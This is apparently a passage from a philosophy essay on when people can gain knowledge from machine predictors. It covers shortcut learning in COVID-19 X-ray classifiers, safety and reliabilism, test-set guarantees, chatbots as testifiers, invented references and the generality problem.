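In the usual example, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus in such cases would be right about four times in five. Yet nobody can know from this figure that a Blue Bus vehicle caused this crash, and the figure does not justify punishing the company or ending the search for witnesses. Vandenburgh explains that the statistic has no direct connection with the crash.

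The comparison fits some programs. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 98% of the time, slightly more often than the clinician's classifier, which is right 97.9% of the time at the hospital with that prevalence. But the program ignores the scans, so nobody could learn from it that a particular patient is healthy.

The Blue Bus case fits the clinician's classifier less well. The Blue Bus company would run 80% of the buses whichever bus had caused the crash, but the classifier's label usually changes with the patient's condition. In this respect the classifier is more like a witness who sees the bus and occasionally mistakes one company's colours for another's. Many people would say that a court can learn whose bus it was from such a witness. If so, an error rate does not by itself make a label merely statistical evidence, although on Dretske's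 definition it would still rule out knowledge.

DeGrave gives an example closer to the Blue Bus. A classifier might detect that a patient is elderly and infer that the patient is more likely to have COVID-19, because the disease is more common among older patients. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but it gives the clinician information about older patients in general and none about this patient's lungs. A clinician who does not realise this and separately allows for the patient's age will count the age twice.

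Vandenburgh concludes that we should trust a predictor only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are true. He uses "trust" to mean treating the output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry. This standard is reasonable for a clinician who is about to close the case, but too strict for one who is only deciding whether to order a cheap follow-up test.

### Which mistakes are close

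Vandenburgh uses safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, to explain what is wrong with shortcuts. He compares a classifier's actual case with similar cases in which it gives the same output. Suppose a program tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. It correctly labels a gull on a lake, but it would have given a warbler there the same label. Vandenburgh therefore counts the correct label as unsafe, and he says the same of any classifier that can report a disease because of the background when the disease is absent.

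The answer then depends on which cases count as similar. Vandenburgh shows that we can't judge this by comparing the pixels of two images, as computer scientists can do to measure the distance between them. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, almost every pixel might have changed, though very little about the world would have been different. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the two images would have the same pixels, but the situations would be very different.

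He uses probability to explain why a classifier can give knowledge in one hospital and not in another. A classifier might reliably distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs but mistake SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Where SARS is very rare, the classifier's COVID-19 labels may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, none of these labels is safe, because each patient labelled as having COVID-19 could easily have been one with SARS. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a predictor was trained or tested on and those it is now used on. Goldman described a human equivalent in 1976. A driver in an area full of fake barn fronts happens to look at one of the few real barns. Intuitively, the driver doesn't know that it is a barn, although the driver's eyes are working perfectly.

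Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. Suppose that in the Blue Bus case twenty small companies run 1% of the buses each, and that the threshold is 5%. Then it is not a close possibility that any particular small company was responsible, so the belief that Blue Bus was responsible counts as safe, even though it has a 20% chance of being false. We could avoid this by grouping the small companies together as "some other company". But if we always group the possible errors together, safety becomes a limit on the total chance of error, which is the same as reliability.

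Vandenburgh's treatment of shortcuts is also in tension with his treatment of deliberate attacks. An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's output by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh says that this prevents knowledge only if such attacks are likely where people use the classifier, just as visitors to an ordinary zoo can recognise zebras even though mules could be disguised as zebras. When he discusses shortcuts, however, he lets cases that may never occur in practice count against knowledge. By that standard, the bird program does not give knowledge even at a lake that warblers never visit, although it could by the standard he applies to attacks.

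The second standard seems better because it also explains the barn example, in which fake barns prevent knowledge only in the area where they stand. But it weakens the argument against shortcuts, since a shortcut would prevent knowledge only where it could easily mislead the user. To tell whether it could, people would need to know about the place where the program is used as well as the program itself.

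Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe a related proposal by Stefan Buijsman that stays within reliabilism. He holds that a process only has to be reliable in a local range of similar circumstances, as long as the range is large enough that its success is not accidental. This avoids judging a classifier by its performance on distant cases, but it also requires a measure of similarity that pixels do not provide.

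### Odd cues that work

An unexpected cue can still be a good one. Doctors treat some collapsed lungs by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and a classifier might label a lung as collapsed because it detects the drain. The connection isn't accidental, because a doctor found the collapse and inserted the drain, which then affected the image. If doctors in some hospital used drains only for collapsed lungs and removed them promptly, the label would depend on the condition almost as reliably as if the classifier detected the collapse itself.

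On Dretske's account, someone could then learn from the label that the patient's lung had collapsed, provided that no other false alarms remained. The doctor who inserted the drain could not learn this from the label, because they already knew it. The classifier would also miss untreated patients, who need it most. So the objection to this shortcut is that it makes the classifier much less useful, even if its positive labels are true and someone can gain knowledge from them.

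In the COVID-19 shortcut, by contrast, the written markers correlated with the disease because researchers had taken the positive and negative images from different places. Nothing maintains that correlation in a new hospital. If some markers there happen to match the patients' conditions, the match is as accidental as two people always telephoning at the same moment, and the markers carry no information about the disease in Dretske's sense. To the extent that the label depends on the markers, it does not depend on the disease in the way he required.

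The verdict is less clear inside the training collections. Every X-ray from GitHub showed an infected patient because of how people had compiled the collections. If we treat that arrangement as a fixed channel condition, an image's source makes it certain whether the patient was infected. A classifier that recognised the source perfectly would then carry information about whether the patients in the held-back images were infected, just as a museum's catalogue number can reveal where a vase came from. The mistake was using the classifier where the arrangement did not hold.

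Vandenburgh gives an example of a program that uses an irrelevant input harmlessly. The program has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an unrelated number *y*, which is either 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if the result is more than 0.5. When both numbers are 1, the result is 1.3, so someone explaining the output could fairly say that *y* contributed to it. But *y* never changes the answer, which is always right. Finding an irrelevant cue inside a network is therefore a reason to test the network further, but does not show that its outputs are unsafe.

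### What a good test score guarantees

The COVID-19 classifiers did well on images they had never processed, but this did not show that they had learned something general. Statistical learning theory explains why. It treats each case as a random draw from a probability distribution, which specifies how often each combination of image and correct label occurs. A classifier's accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels a new draw from the same distribution.

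If developers have finished training a classifier and then test it on *N* fresh, independent cases, its score will probably be close to its accuracy. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound:

P(score and accuracy differ by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

With 5,000 randomly drawn test cases, there is less than a 4% chance that a classifier's accuracy on the test will differ from its true accuracy by two percentage points or more. This bound holds whatever the classifier does internally, so the testers don't need to understand how it works. But the bound applies before the testers draw the sample, and an unlucky sample can still mislead them.

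Developers can easily lose this guarantee by using the test cases to choose between several versions of a classifier, because the winner's score will then tend to overstate its accuracy. Grote and colleagues therefore say that a test set is good for only one use. Scores on the training cases are even less informative. A curve with enough bends can pass through every dot in a random set without predicting where the next one will fall. The theory can still give a guarantee based on training cases if the program searches a limited enough family of functions. Deep learning usually searches families with no such limit, and a deep network can fit pure noise in training and then fail completely on new cases.

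The images that DeGrave's team held back came from the same collections as the training images, so the high scores on them were good evidence of how the classifiers would do on more images from those collections. They were no evidence of how the classifiers would do at a new hospital, because the theory's guarantees don't cover a different distribution. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is equally accurate for every group of patients, or identify which of the classifier's labels are wrong.

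Distributions also change over time. Grote and colleagues give the example of the virus that causes COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer helped to predict infection. Predictions can also cause such changes. If an epidemic model forecasts few cases, a government may relax a lockdown, and people then begin to mix. No known method is guaranteed to work against all of these shifts, so developers rely on trial and error, including tests on data from elsewhere and repeated retraining. Grote and colleagues add that, outside textbook cases, people often cannot tell whether a statistical relationship will make a predictor fail or help it keep working.

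### Learning without knowledge, as a theorem

Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) define the difference between true belief and knowledge mathematically in *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge*. They start with a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be. A person learns that something is true if data make them more confident of it than someone without the data would be. To acquire knowledge, they must also keep the actual world among the possibilities and become more confident in it, or in worlds close to it. Full knowledge requires certainty about which world is actual.

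In one of their examples, an observer tries to work out which of ten cities a woman lives in. Four of the cities are in the north, and the data show only whether hers is one of them. If it is, the observer can become certain that she lives in the north, but must divide this confidence equally among the four northern cities, so the true one gets only 25%. More data of the same kind will not help. In general, *n* yes-or-no features can separate at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so full knowledge in every case requires *n* to be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, rounded up, which is four for ten cities.

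Full knowledge in this sense requires far more than people ordinarily mean by knowledge. Someone can know that a friend lives in Scotland without knowing which town. By the weaker definition, the observer acquires knowledge because the data raise the probability of the true city from 10% to 25%. Someone who becomes certain that the woman lives in one northern city when she actually lives in another does not acquire knowledge by this definition. This person rightly believes that she lives in the north, but has ruled out the actual world.

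A clinician could be in the same position, certain that signs in the lungs produced a correct label when a written marker did. If each possible world includes the cause of the label, the clinician has ruled out the actual world and does not know that the patient is ill. But if the worlds differ only in whether the patient is ill, there are only two, and one yes-or-no feature is enough for full knowledge. The mathematics does not determine which description to use. Under the more detailed one, a driver with a firm but mistaken theory of how fuel gauges work would also lack knowledge of the fuel level, which seems wrong. The theorem makes the question more precise, but someone still has to decide which facts about a source its user must get right.

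### Looking for shortcuts without understanding the network

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what inside a network, or in its input, affects its output. Vandenburgh proposes using them to look for cases where the network would go wrong. This is more modest than using them to see a network's reasons, as is sometimes proposed. Critics of that use reply that the results are too hard to interpret. If a saliency map highlights a corner of the image, researchers can test whether the corner matters, and they can find that it does even if nobody understands how. DeGrave's team, for example, combined healthy lungs with background features from infected patients, and the classifiers did worse on these images.

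People can therefore find a shortcut without finding the mechanism behind it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet reported identifying the circuit that carries out such a shortcut in a medical network of this type. But the clinician can act without knowing the circuit. If tests show that old scars trigger the label "disease", the clinician has a defeater for positive labels on scans with scars, and can send those scans to a radiologist.

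A reassuring result is harder to interpret. A saliency map shows where in the image the network is sensitive, but not to which property. If images of infected patients are sharper, a network could respond to sharpness within the lungs, and the map would highlight the area a doctor would want it to. Janizek also warns that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many. If testers change the markers on a thousand scans and the labels stay the same, the clinician has good reason to stop worrying about the markers, but the test provides little evidence about a cue that nobody has thought of changing.

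## Machines that answer in sentences

A classifier displays one of a few words that its designers chose in advance, but a chatbot composes whole sentences, and people often read them as they would a message from a colleague. Suppose the clinician asks a chatbot whether a patient on simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, can drink grapefruit juice. It answers that the juice can raise the level of the drug in the blood, in the same words a pharmacist could have used in an email. The answer is true, and the clinician believes it.

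Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it produces text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not include looking anything up, though developers can connect the model to a search engine or database.

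If the chatbot's answer is testimony, Burge's Acceptance Principle might allow the clinician to believe it without any evidence about the chatbot. If it is more like the reading of a gauge, most accounts require the clinician to have some experience of the chatbot, or reports from people who have tested it. The classification affects what the clinician needs to believe the answer, and who is to blame if it is wrong. It does not decide whether the clinician knows about the grapefruit juice, since people can gain knowledge from gauges and can fail to gain it from speakers.

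### Wheeler and Freiman on what counts as testimony

Most philosophers of testimony think only persons can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust. The last assumption draws on Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which others can betray, and reliance, which they can only disappoint. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer outputs something false, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer.

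Billy Wheeler argued in 2020 that some robots can testify. Ganapini (2021) explains in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* that Wheeler starts from the difference between relying on a watch and trusting a person. Trust between people creates bonds, and on some views these bonds let a hearer believe a speaker without positive evidence. Wheeler suggests that if people come to see robots as honest or deceitful, and form relationships with them, robots will in practice take part in the exchange that makes testimony possible. According to Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Wheeler's criterion for a testifier is the ability to deceive or withhold information when the situation calls for it. Wheeler then applies a reliabilist theory, on which a robot's testimony justifies a belief only if the robot is reliable.

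Most of the user's justification comes from this last condition, that the robot be reliable, and calling its output testimony adds little. Seeing a robot as honest also doesn't make it honest, since people see successful con men as honest too.

Philosophers also dispute whether machines can meet the deception criterion. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, recall Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that a machine cannot be insincere, because if its output departs from the inner state that normally produces it, the machine has merely broken down. Language models do not fit this description well. A model that has not broken down may output that the brakes are sound when asked to play a dishonest car dealer, and then output that they are faulty when asked to drop the part. So perhaps a chatbot can meet Wheeler's criterion, but its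 ability to produce falsehoods on request is not a good reason to believe its output without evidence.

Freiman has tried to classify speaking machines as something between people and instruments. In 2020, Freiman and Miller called the output of these machines "quasi-testimony" and listed four ways in which the machines differ from human speakers. Machines are not playful, they keep to scripts and narrow contexts, small errors in their input can cause big errors in their output, and they have no moral worth. The first two differences applied to the voice assistants of the time but do not apply to current language models, which write jokes and change subject easily. In 2023, Freiman proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, in which the source is not human, like an instrument, but the content comes in sentences, as in testimony.

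Iizuka objected that Freiman had not explained when such a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Freiman's paper of 2024 does offer a definition. A person obtains knowledge by "AI-testimony" if four things are true:

- a chatbot's output states a proposition, or the person can infer the proposition from it;
- an AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other person directly involved;
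- the person perceives it much as they would perceive a human being's testimony;
- the proposition is true.

These conditions are too weak for knowledge because none of them requires reliability. Under them, a chatbot that answered at random would give its user knowledge whenever it happened to be right, just as the stopped clock would at noon. The similarity condition also seems irrelevant. A humanoid robot with a calm voice may be more persuasive than text on a screen, but its answers are no more likely to be true. The definition works better as an account of which outputs belong in the new category than of when they give knowledge.

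*How is "AI testimony" possible?* takes the opposite side from Freiman's earlier work, using an argument about deception to defend AI testimony and concluding that the notion of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Álvarez and Espinosa also reject the notion, but because they think machines do not come close enough to testifying. They follow Paul Faulkner's theory, on which a hearer's dependence gives the speaker a reason to be honest, and speakers who abuse that dependence lose their reputation. A chatbot has no reputation to protect, and a single false answer to one user will rarely damage the reputation of the company behind it.

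Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors but received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. An answer like this can be valuable because it gives a doctor a possible diagnosis to test, even if nobody could know from the answer alone that the diagnosis is correct.

### Iizuka on how the user takes the answer

Iizuka thinks we should classify beliefs formed from a chatbot's output by how the user treats that output, not by what the chatbot is. A user who takes an answer at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who uses the answer to work out something else regards it as an instrument. Iizuka compares the second user to someone who sets a clock ten minutes fast, sees that it shows 1:55 and concludes that the time is about 1:45. The owner can learn the time from the clock because its error is stable.

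His chatbot example comes from translating philosophy into Japanese. ChatGPT often translated "defeat", in the sense that gives us "defeater", with a word for losing a contest. Someone who had noticed this could substitute the right term and get a good translation. People can also learn a chatbot's quirks more easily than a human speaker's, because they can ask it the same question many times without being rude and share what they find with millions of other users.

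This explains how people can learn from partly false output, but only when the errors follow a pattern. If a model invents a date, for example, readers have no rule for working out the right one. The patterns may also change when the developer updates the model. Hatherley described the same problem for doctors who have learned how a diagnostic system tends to behave.

Users who take answers at face value may still be selective about which ones they believe. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the proportion of the chatbot's answers that are true, and let *b* be the chance that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is then

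*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of the answers are true and the user judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. A selective user can therefore form reliable beliefs from an unreliable source. If the user judges no better than a coin toss, only 60% of the accepted answers are true. If false answers tend to be more convincing than true ones, so that the user judges only 30% correctly, about 39% are true.

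Iizuka does not claim to know which of these situations users are in. People may have learned to notice hesitation or evasiveness in other people, but a chatbot's false answers may show different signs or none. Users may also fail to apply the right checks because they unconsciously treat the chatbot as a person, which psychologists call the ELIZA effect after an early chatbot. Treating a chatbot as a testifier therefore does not give the user the reasons for belief that a speaker would. Iizuka accepts this, since he thinks the justification of such beliefs depends on the chatbot's actual reliability and the user's actual skill.

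Others also set aside the question of what a chatbot really is. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, treat language models as cognitive artifacts, objects people use to help them think. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* recommends modelling AI's place among our sources by treating it, where appropriate, as if it were a human testifier. A useful model can still be wrong in places, and this matters when the question is whether the user needs evidence.

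### Who answers for the answer

Some philosophers deny that the user's attitude can turn a machine into a testifier, because they think asserting something means taking responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, base this view on the work of Robert Brandom. For Brandom, someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper must be ready to defend the claim and to accept that the object conducts electricity. The commitment extends to action, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without understanding that this is a reason to leave has not really made the claim.

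Sparrow and Flenady add the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. They conclude that a machine cannot assert, and that its output alone gives nobody a reason for belief. They call this the testimony gap. A person, such as a designer or a regulator, can bridge it by vouching for the machine, but is then responsible for its output. If the output is false, blaming the machine may excuse that person, but it does not justify the claim.

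They compare a chatbot to Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Brandom accepts that people can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably occur together. But they cannot ask the parrot to defend a claim, because it has not made one.

The parrot seems to count against the stronger part of Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion. A hermit who has seen the parrot get it right a thousand times has an excellent reason to think that something red is nearby, even if nobody else vouches for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the hermit now vouches for it. But then vouching can just mean having evidence that the outputs match the facts, which is what Hume required for speakers and Sosa for gauges. Their argument gives a good reason to think that chatbot users need such evidence, from their own experience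 or from someone else, but it does not show that users who have it lack knowledge.

It is often unclear who vouches for a chatbot. Chatbot companies commonly warn users to check the answers, and nobody at these companies has read the sentence about grapefruit juice. Someone might vouch for the chatbot's general record on questions about medicines, but that would support this answer only as one of many such answers.

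Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists can normally rely on an opaque instrument because they trust a colleague who understands it and takes responsibility for it. For Koskinen this trust is moral, since a colleague could betray it through fraud or carelessness. When an AI system is opaque even to its developers, nobody can take full responsibility for it. Koskinen describes a small printed patch of swirling colours that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers think it works because the classifiers detect the most salient object, but the explanation is not entirely clear.

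Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism describes how scientists now use opaque systems, but objects that it replaces trust in accountable people with reliance on a process. One could reply that people can be accountable for testing a system properly without understanding how it works, just as researchers can be accountable for a drug trial when nobody knows how the drug works. Koskinen would call this only partial responsibility, because testers cannot answer for value judgements hidden in the system. This may be a good reason for scientists to limit their use of opaque systems, but a scientist could still know a particular result even if nobody was fully accountable for it.

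### Burge's argument and the chatbot

Burge argued from an intelligible message to a rational source, and from a rational source to the truth. His argument concerned speakers, and the extension to language models below is not a view he stated. Other philosophers have published arguments similar to some of the steps in this extension.

Intelligible text is a weaker sign of a rational source than it used to be. Until recently, readers could safely assume that a person had written several fluent, relevant paragraphs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and denies that a model's sentences mean anything. In one example, Sita finds a trail that looks like English writing. She reads it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, but if pressed she will agree that it has no meaning. If chatbots' answers are like this trail, they only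 seem intelligible, and Burge's argument, which starts from intelligibility, does not apply to them. The paper allows that a photocopy of a book keeps the book's meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. A sentence that a model reproduces from a textbook might keep its meaning in the same way, but a newly composed answer could not, because it is not a copy.

A language model might instead be a rational source itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny this, arguing that such models continue patterns in text and do not form beliefs. Their view has become harder to defend now that AI systems have settled open problems in mathematics, since finding a new proof at least looks like reasoning. Burge was also willing to count an intelligent blob as a speaker, and he did not need a very demanding notion of assertion. Graham notes that Burge's phrase "present-as-true" covers a broad range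 of speech acts, so a machine that could not assert in Brandom's sense might still present something as true.

Even if the model is rational, Graham's objection to Burge still applies, because being rational does not make a source truthful. If fear for their reputation keeps people honest, we have to find out what keeps a chatbot truthful. Training might do so if developers reward true answers and penalise confident guesses, but it might also make the chatbot less truthful. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training incentives can produce patterns that resemble deception in a system with no intention of deceiving anyone. Someone has to investigate the particular model to find out which effect training has had, so the nature of reason alone cannot give users a default right to believe it.

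There are certainly rational people further back in the chain. Pharmacologists measured what grapefruit juice does to simvastatin, and other people repeated their findings in the textbooks and leaflets that developers used to train the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a chain of testimony must lead back to someone who knows the fact directly, for instance by perception, and the pharmacologists seem to qualify. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) traces such a route from the world to human writing, then to tokens, to a trained model, and to an output that readers interpret as a claim about the world. The output may or may not match the facts.

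None of the writers was answering the clinician, so the clinician cannot take their word for the answer. They could still be part of what Burge called the extended body of warrant. He came to accept that a chain can be a good route to truth even if nobody in it knows the fact, which allows for a link that has no knowledge at all.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives the best published account of when the history behind a language model's answer is good enough to support it. On this view, a model inherits what people have said in testimony but not their standing as testifiers. The history supports the answer only if corrections meant to get the facts right survive both the selection of text and the training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice better than it preserves who made a claim, where the claim came from and what counts against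 it.

Suppose a journal withdraws a drug study after a thousand web pages have repeated its main result, and only a dozen report the withdrawal. A model trained on all of them may reproduce the result without the correction. In Burge's comparison with memory, the model would be like someone who remembers the result but has forgotten that it was withdrawn. The grapefruit effect does not have this problem, because many good sources report it and none has retracted it. The route may be good in that case, but the clinician still needs their own warrant for accepting the answer, since in Burge's account the chain adds to the hearer's entitlement and does not replace it.

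The clinician's ability to understand speech might provide that entitlement, if it is reliable in normal conditions. On Graham's reading of Burge, these include the conditions in which the hearer learned to talk. Adults who grew up before chatbots did not learn to talk from machines, so they are outside their normal conditions when they read machine text. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) reaches a similar result without Burge's theory. He surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Iizuka similarly doubts whether people's checks work on machines.

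On Burge's account, a person does not lose an entitlement just by being outside normal conditions, as the example of the traveller in the town of liars showed. Someone who reads an email and has no idea that a language model wrote it may therefore be entitled to believe it. The clinician, however, opened a chatbot and knows that no person is composing the replies. That knowledge seems to remove the default entitlement, or at least to mean that the clinician needs some reason to think the chatbot resembles a speaker in the ways that matter. A year of checked answers could provide that reason.

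Children who learn to talk partly by talking to chatbots might be entitled to believe a chatbot even when their parents are not. If machines help form the children's ability to understand speech, the normal conditions for that ability might include machines. Whether Burge's theory gives them this entitlement depends on how much weight it gives to the conditions in which a person learns language, compared with those in which the species acquired it, and he says little about this.

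### Would the sentence have appeared if it were false?

Dretske's theory is easier to apply because it does not require a speaker. The chatbot's sentence must be one that would not have appeared unless it were true, and this connection must cause the user's belief. Some of a chatbot's answers can meet these conditions while others do not.

Suppose the model produced the sentence about grapefruit juice from its training alone. If the juice had no effect, pharmacologists would presumably have found none, textbooks would not describe one, and the chatbot would almost certainly have answered differently. Its answer therefore depends on the fact through what people wrote. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a model draws true and false continuations from the same probability distribution, and that it is right only when this distribution "happens to coincide" with the facts or something outside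 the model constrains it. This is misleading about well-documented facts. The model's probabilities match the effect of grapefruit juice because that effect led people to write about it.

The dependence has limits, however. "Almost certainly" falls short of the probability of 1 that Dretske required. And once training ends, the model, like a printed atlas, does not change when the facts do. A regulator can lower a drug's maximum dose without changing what the model outputs. The clinician can therefore learn about the present in this way only where the facts rarely change.

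A more serious difficulty is that a guess may look the same as a well-grounded answer. If the clinician asks about a rare drug that the training text hardly mentions, the model may produce an equally fluent sentence based on little more than what such sentences usually look like. Users are then like the friend who could not tell whether Mary had looked out of the window or consulted an astrological table. They can do better by knowing which subjects are well documented and asking only about those.

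Suppose the clinician then asks for a study to support the answer, and the chatbot supplies a reference with plausible authors, a real journal and a recent year, but no such article exists. The reference has the right form because the training text contains many references, and the chatbot would have produced it whether or not the article existed. By Dretske's definition, it therefore carries no information that the article exists. This would be true even if someone happened to have published an article with exactly those details. A clinician who believed in the article would then be right by luck, like the man who read the correct time from a stopped clock.

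An invented reference is easy to detect. The clinician can look for the article in the journal, which takes a few minutes and does not depend on the chatbot. This is like running a proof checker on an opaque system's proof. But finding the article shows only that it exists. The clinician has to read it to learn whether it supports the answer.

Developers can also have the program search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. The answer may then depend on the current state of the world. *The Polite Liar* describes a chatbot that outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. The chatbot would have output the same sentence if the package had been lost. With access to accurate tracking data, the same words could carry information about the package, because a delay would change the data and so the answer. Freiman describes Helen, a virtual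 assistant that reported the number of COVID-19 vaccine doses given worldwide, using figures from the World Health Organization's dashboard. Like the airport announcements Fricker discussed, Helen mostly relayed what people had already found out.

By Dretske's xerox principle, the answer can carry information about the world through the document, but only if the document is right and the model follows it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested language models with different kinds of evidence. The models answered accurately and with high confidence when the evidence fitted the question, but inconsistently when it conflicted. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their accuracy and their confidence. So the clinician has less reason to rely on the answer if the search found two leaflets that disagree, and may never learn about the disagreement.

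A link to the document helps with this. Just as George's friend would have learned more from the word "Médoc", a chatbot's user can learn more if the display shows whether an answer is based on documents or on training alone. Once the clinician reads the leaflet, the belief rests on what a pharmacist or a regulator wrote. The Acceptance Principle then covers the belief in the ordinary way, and the chatbot has served as an index.

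### Claims about inner states

People seem to treat chatbots as speakers on most subjects, but not when the answers are about the chatbot itself. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) uses Edward Craig's distinction, which Miranda Fricker adopted, between informants, who tell us things, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, as they would with an informant. If a chatbot outputs that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, people consider whether this is true, but if it outputs that it finds a problem interesting, they usually dismiss the sentence without considering it.

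Petruzella complains that people stop treating chatbots as informants just where that status might create moral obligations, and that they have no good reason to do so. Petruzella does not claim that chatbots have feelings. People may say that the model merely learned to talk about feelings from human writing, but it learned about the Battle of Hastings the same way.

Arguing with a machine does not make it an informant, since drivers have long argued with their navigation systems. Dretske's test also gives a reason to treat a model's factual answers differently from its reports of its inner states. What people wrote about 1066 depended on what happened that year, but what they wrote about interest and boredom depended on their own states, not on those of a program that did not yet exist. Petruzella discusses a version of this reply, in which a "warrant-conferring pipeline" leads from evidence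 through scholarship and training to factual answers, but nothing similar leads to reports of a model's inner states. Petruzella answers that nobody demands such a pipeline from a person who reports being in pain, and that we trust factual answers mainly because we can check them. Both points are fair, but neither gives us reason to think that a model's report depends on its states.

The test applies just as strictly to models' denials of consciousness. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where models' statements about themselves come from. The standard denial was almost absent from the huge body of text used in the first stage of training but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. A further stage of training then suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious. A model trained this way would apparently output the denial whether or not it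 was conscious, so the denial is no better evidence than the claims it replaced. Petruzella also objects to people who accept the denials but dismiss the affirmations as products of training.

Šekrst holds that a model's statement about itself can count as evidence only if, roughly, the words refer to the model's own states and those states help cause the words. Researchers could discover that some reports meet these conditions, and Petruzella cites early work that found internal structures correlated with what models output about themselves. Reports of uncertainty are the easiest to investigate, because anyone with a list of correct answers can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

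## How a user can tell that a predictor is reliable

People can test any predictor by comparing its outputs with correct answers. They have to decide which outputs to count, and they have to get the correct answers from somewhere other than the predictor.

### One answer with three success rates

Suppose the clinician asks a chatbot how far to reduce the dose of a rarely prescribed antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, and the chatbot outputs a figure. The hospital's pharmacists have been checking the chatbot's answers against reference books, with these (invented) results:

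| Answers counted | Number checked | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| All factual answers | 10,000 | 90% |
| Answers about medicines | 1,000 | 97% |
| Answers about doses of rarely prescribed medicines | 10 | 60% |

The answer about the antibiotic belongs to all three classes, and the pharmacists counted correctly each time. Whether the clinician is relying on a reliable process seems to depend on which class we choose. This is the generality problem, which Goldman ran into in 1979. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists had no principled way to choose, and that their theory would not settle which beliefs are justified until they found one.

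The members of the narrowest class most resemble the case at hand, but narrower classes contain fewer recorded cases and so provide less evidence. Six true answers out of ten, for example, are compatible with a long-run rate between about 26% and 88%. Hans Reichenbach, who wrote about the same difficulty in probability theory, advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. This is sensible advice for someone deciding what to believe. It works less well as part of a theory of knowledge, because whether the clinician knows the dose should not depend on which records the pharmacists kept.

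A user can often manage without solving the problem. A narrower class matters when there is some reason to think that its distinguishing feature affects whether the outputs are true. Unlike the day of the week, rarity is such a feature, because a model has had little text about rare drugs to learn from. So the clinician should not rely on the 97% figure, even though it comes from a hundred times as many answers as the 60% figure. Ten answers are too few to establish the true rate, but they are reason enough for the clinician to check the reference book.

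### Which errors count

A success rate also depends on which errors it includes. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, points out that when a process sorts cases into two groups, producing mostly true beliefs can mean four things. Two of the measures, specificity and recall, are familiar from the clinician's classifier. Recall is another name for a test's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it finds. The others are precision, the share of positive labels that are true, and negative predictive value, the share of negative labels that are true. A process can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. At the hospital where the disease is rare, only the classifier's precision is poor.

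Palermos argues that the right measure depends on what a person is trying to know. An art collector who wants to buy a genuine Picasso needs high precision, but can overlook many other Picassos. If the collector wants to buy every Picasso, recall matters too. Someone who deletes emails a program has marked unimportant needs those negative labels to be right. Palermos thinks epistemologists have concentrated on precision because they were interested in knowing that something is so, and have neglected what it takes to know most or all of the things of some kind.

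Palermos concludes that whether a process leads to knowledge depends on the person's goal, which seems slightly too strong. A collector who misses half the world's Picassos can still know that the one on the wall is genuine, so low recall limits how much the collector knows but doesn't undermine what the collector does know. The distinction between precision and recall is still useful in practice. A single figure for accuracy gives neither the precision, which a clinician with one positive label needs, nor the recall, which a health service needs if it wants to find every case in a town.

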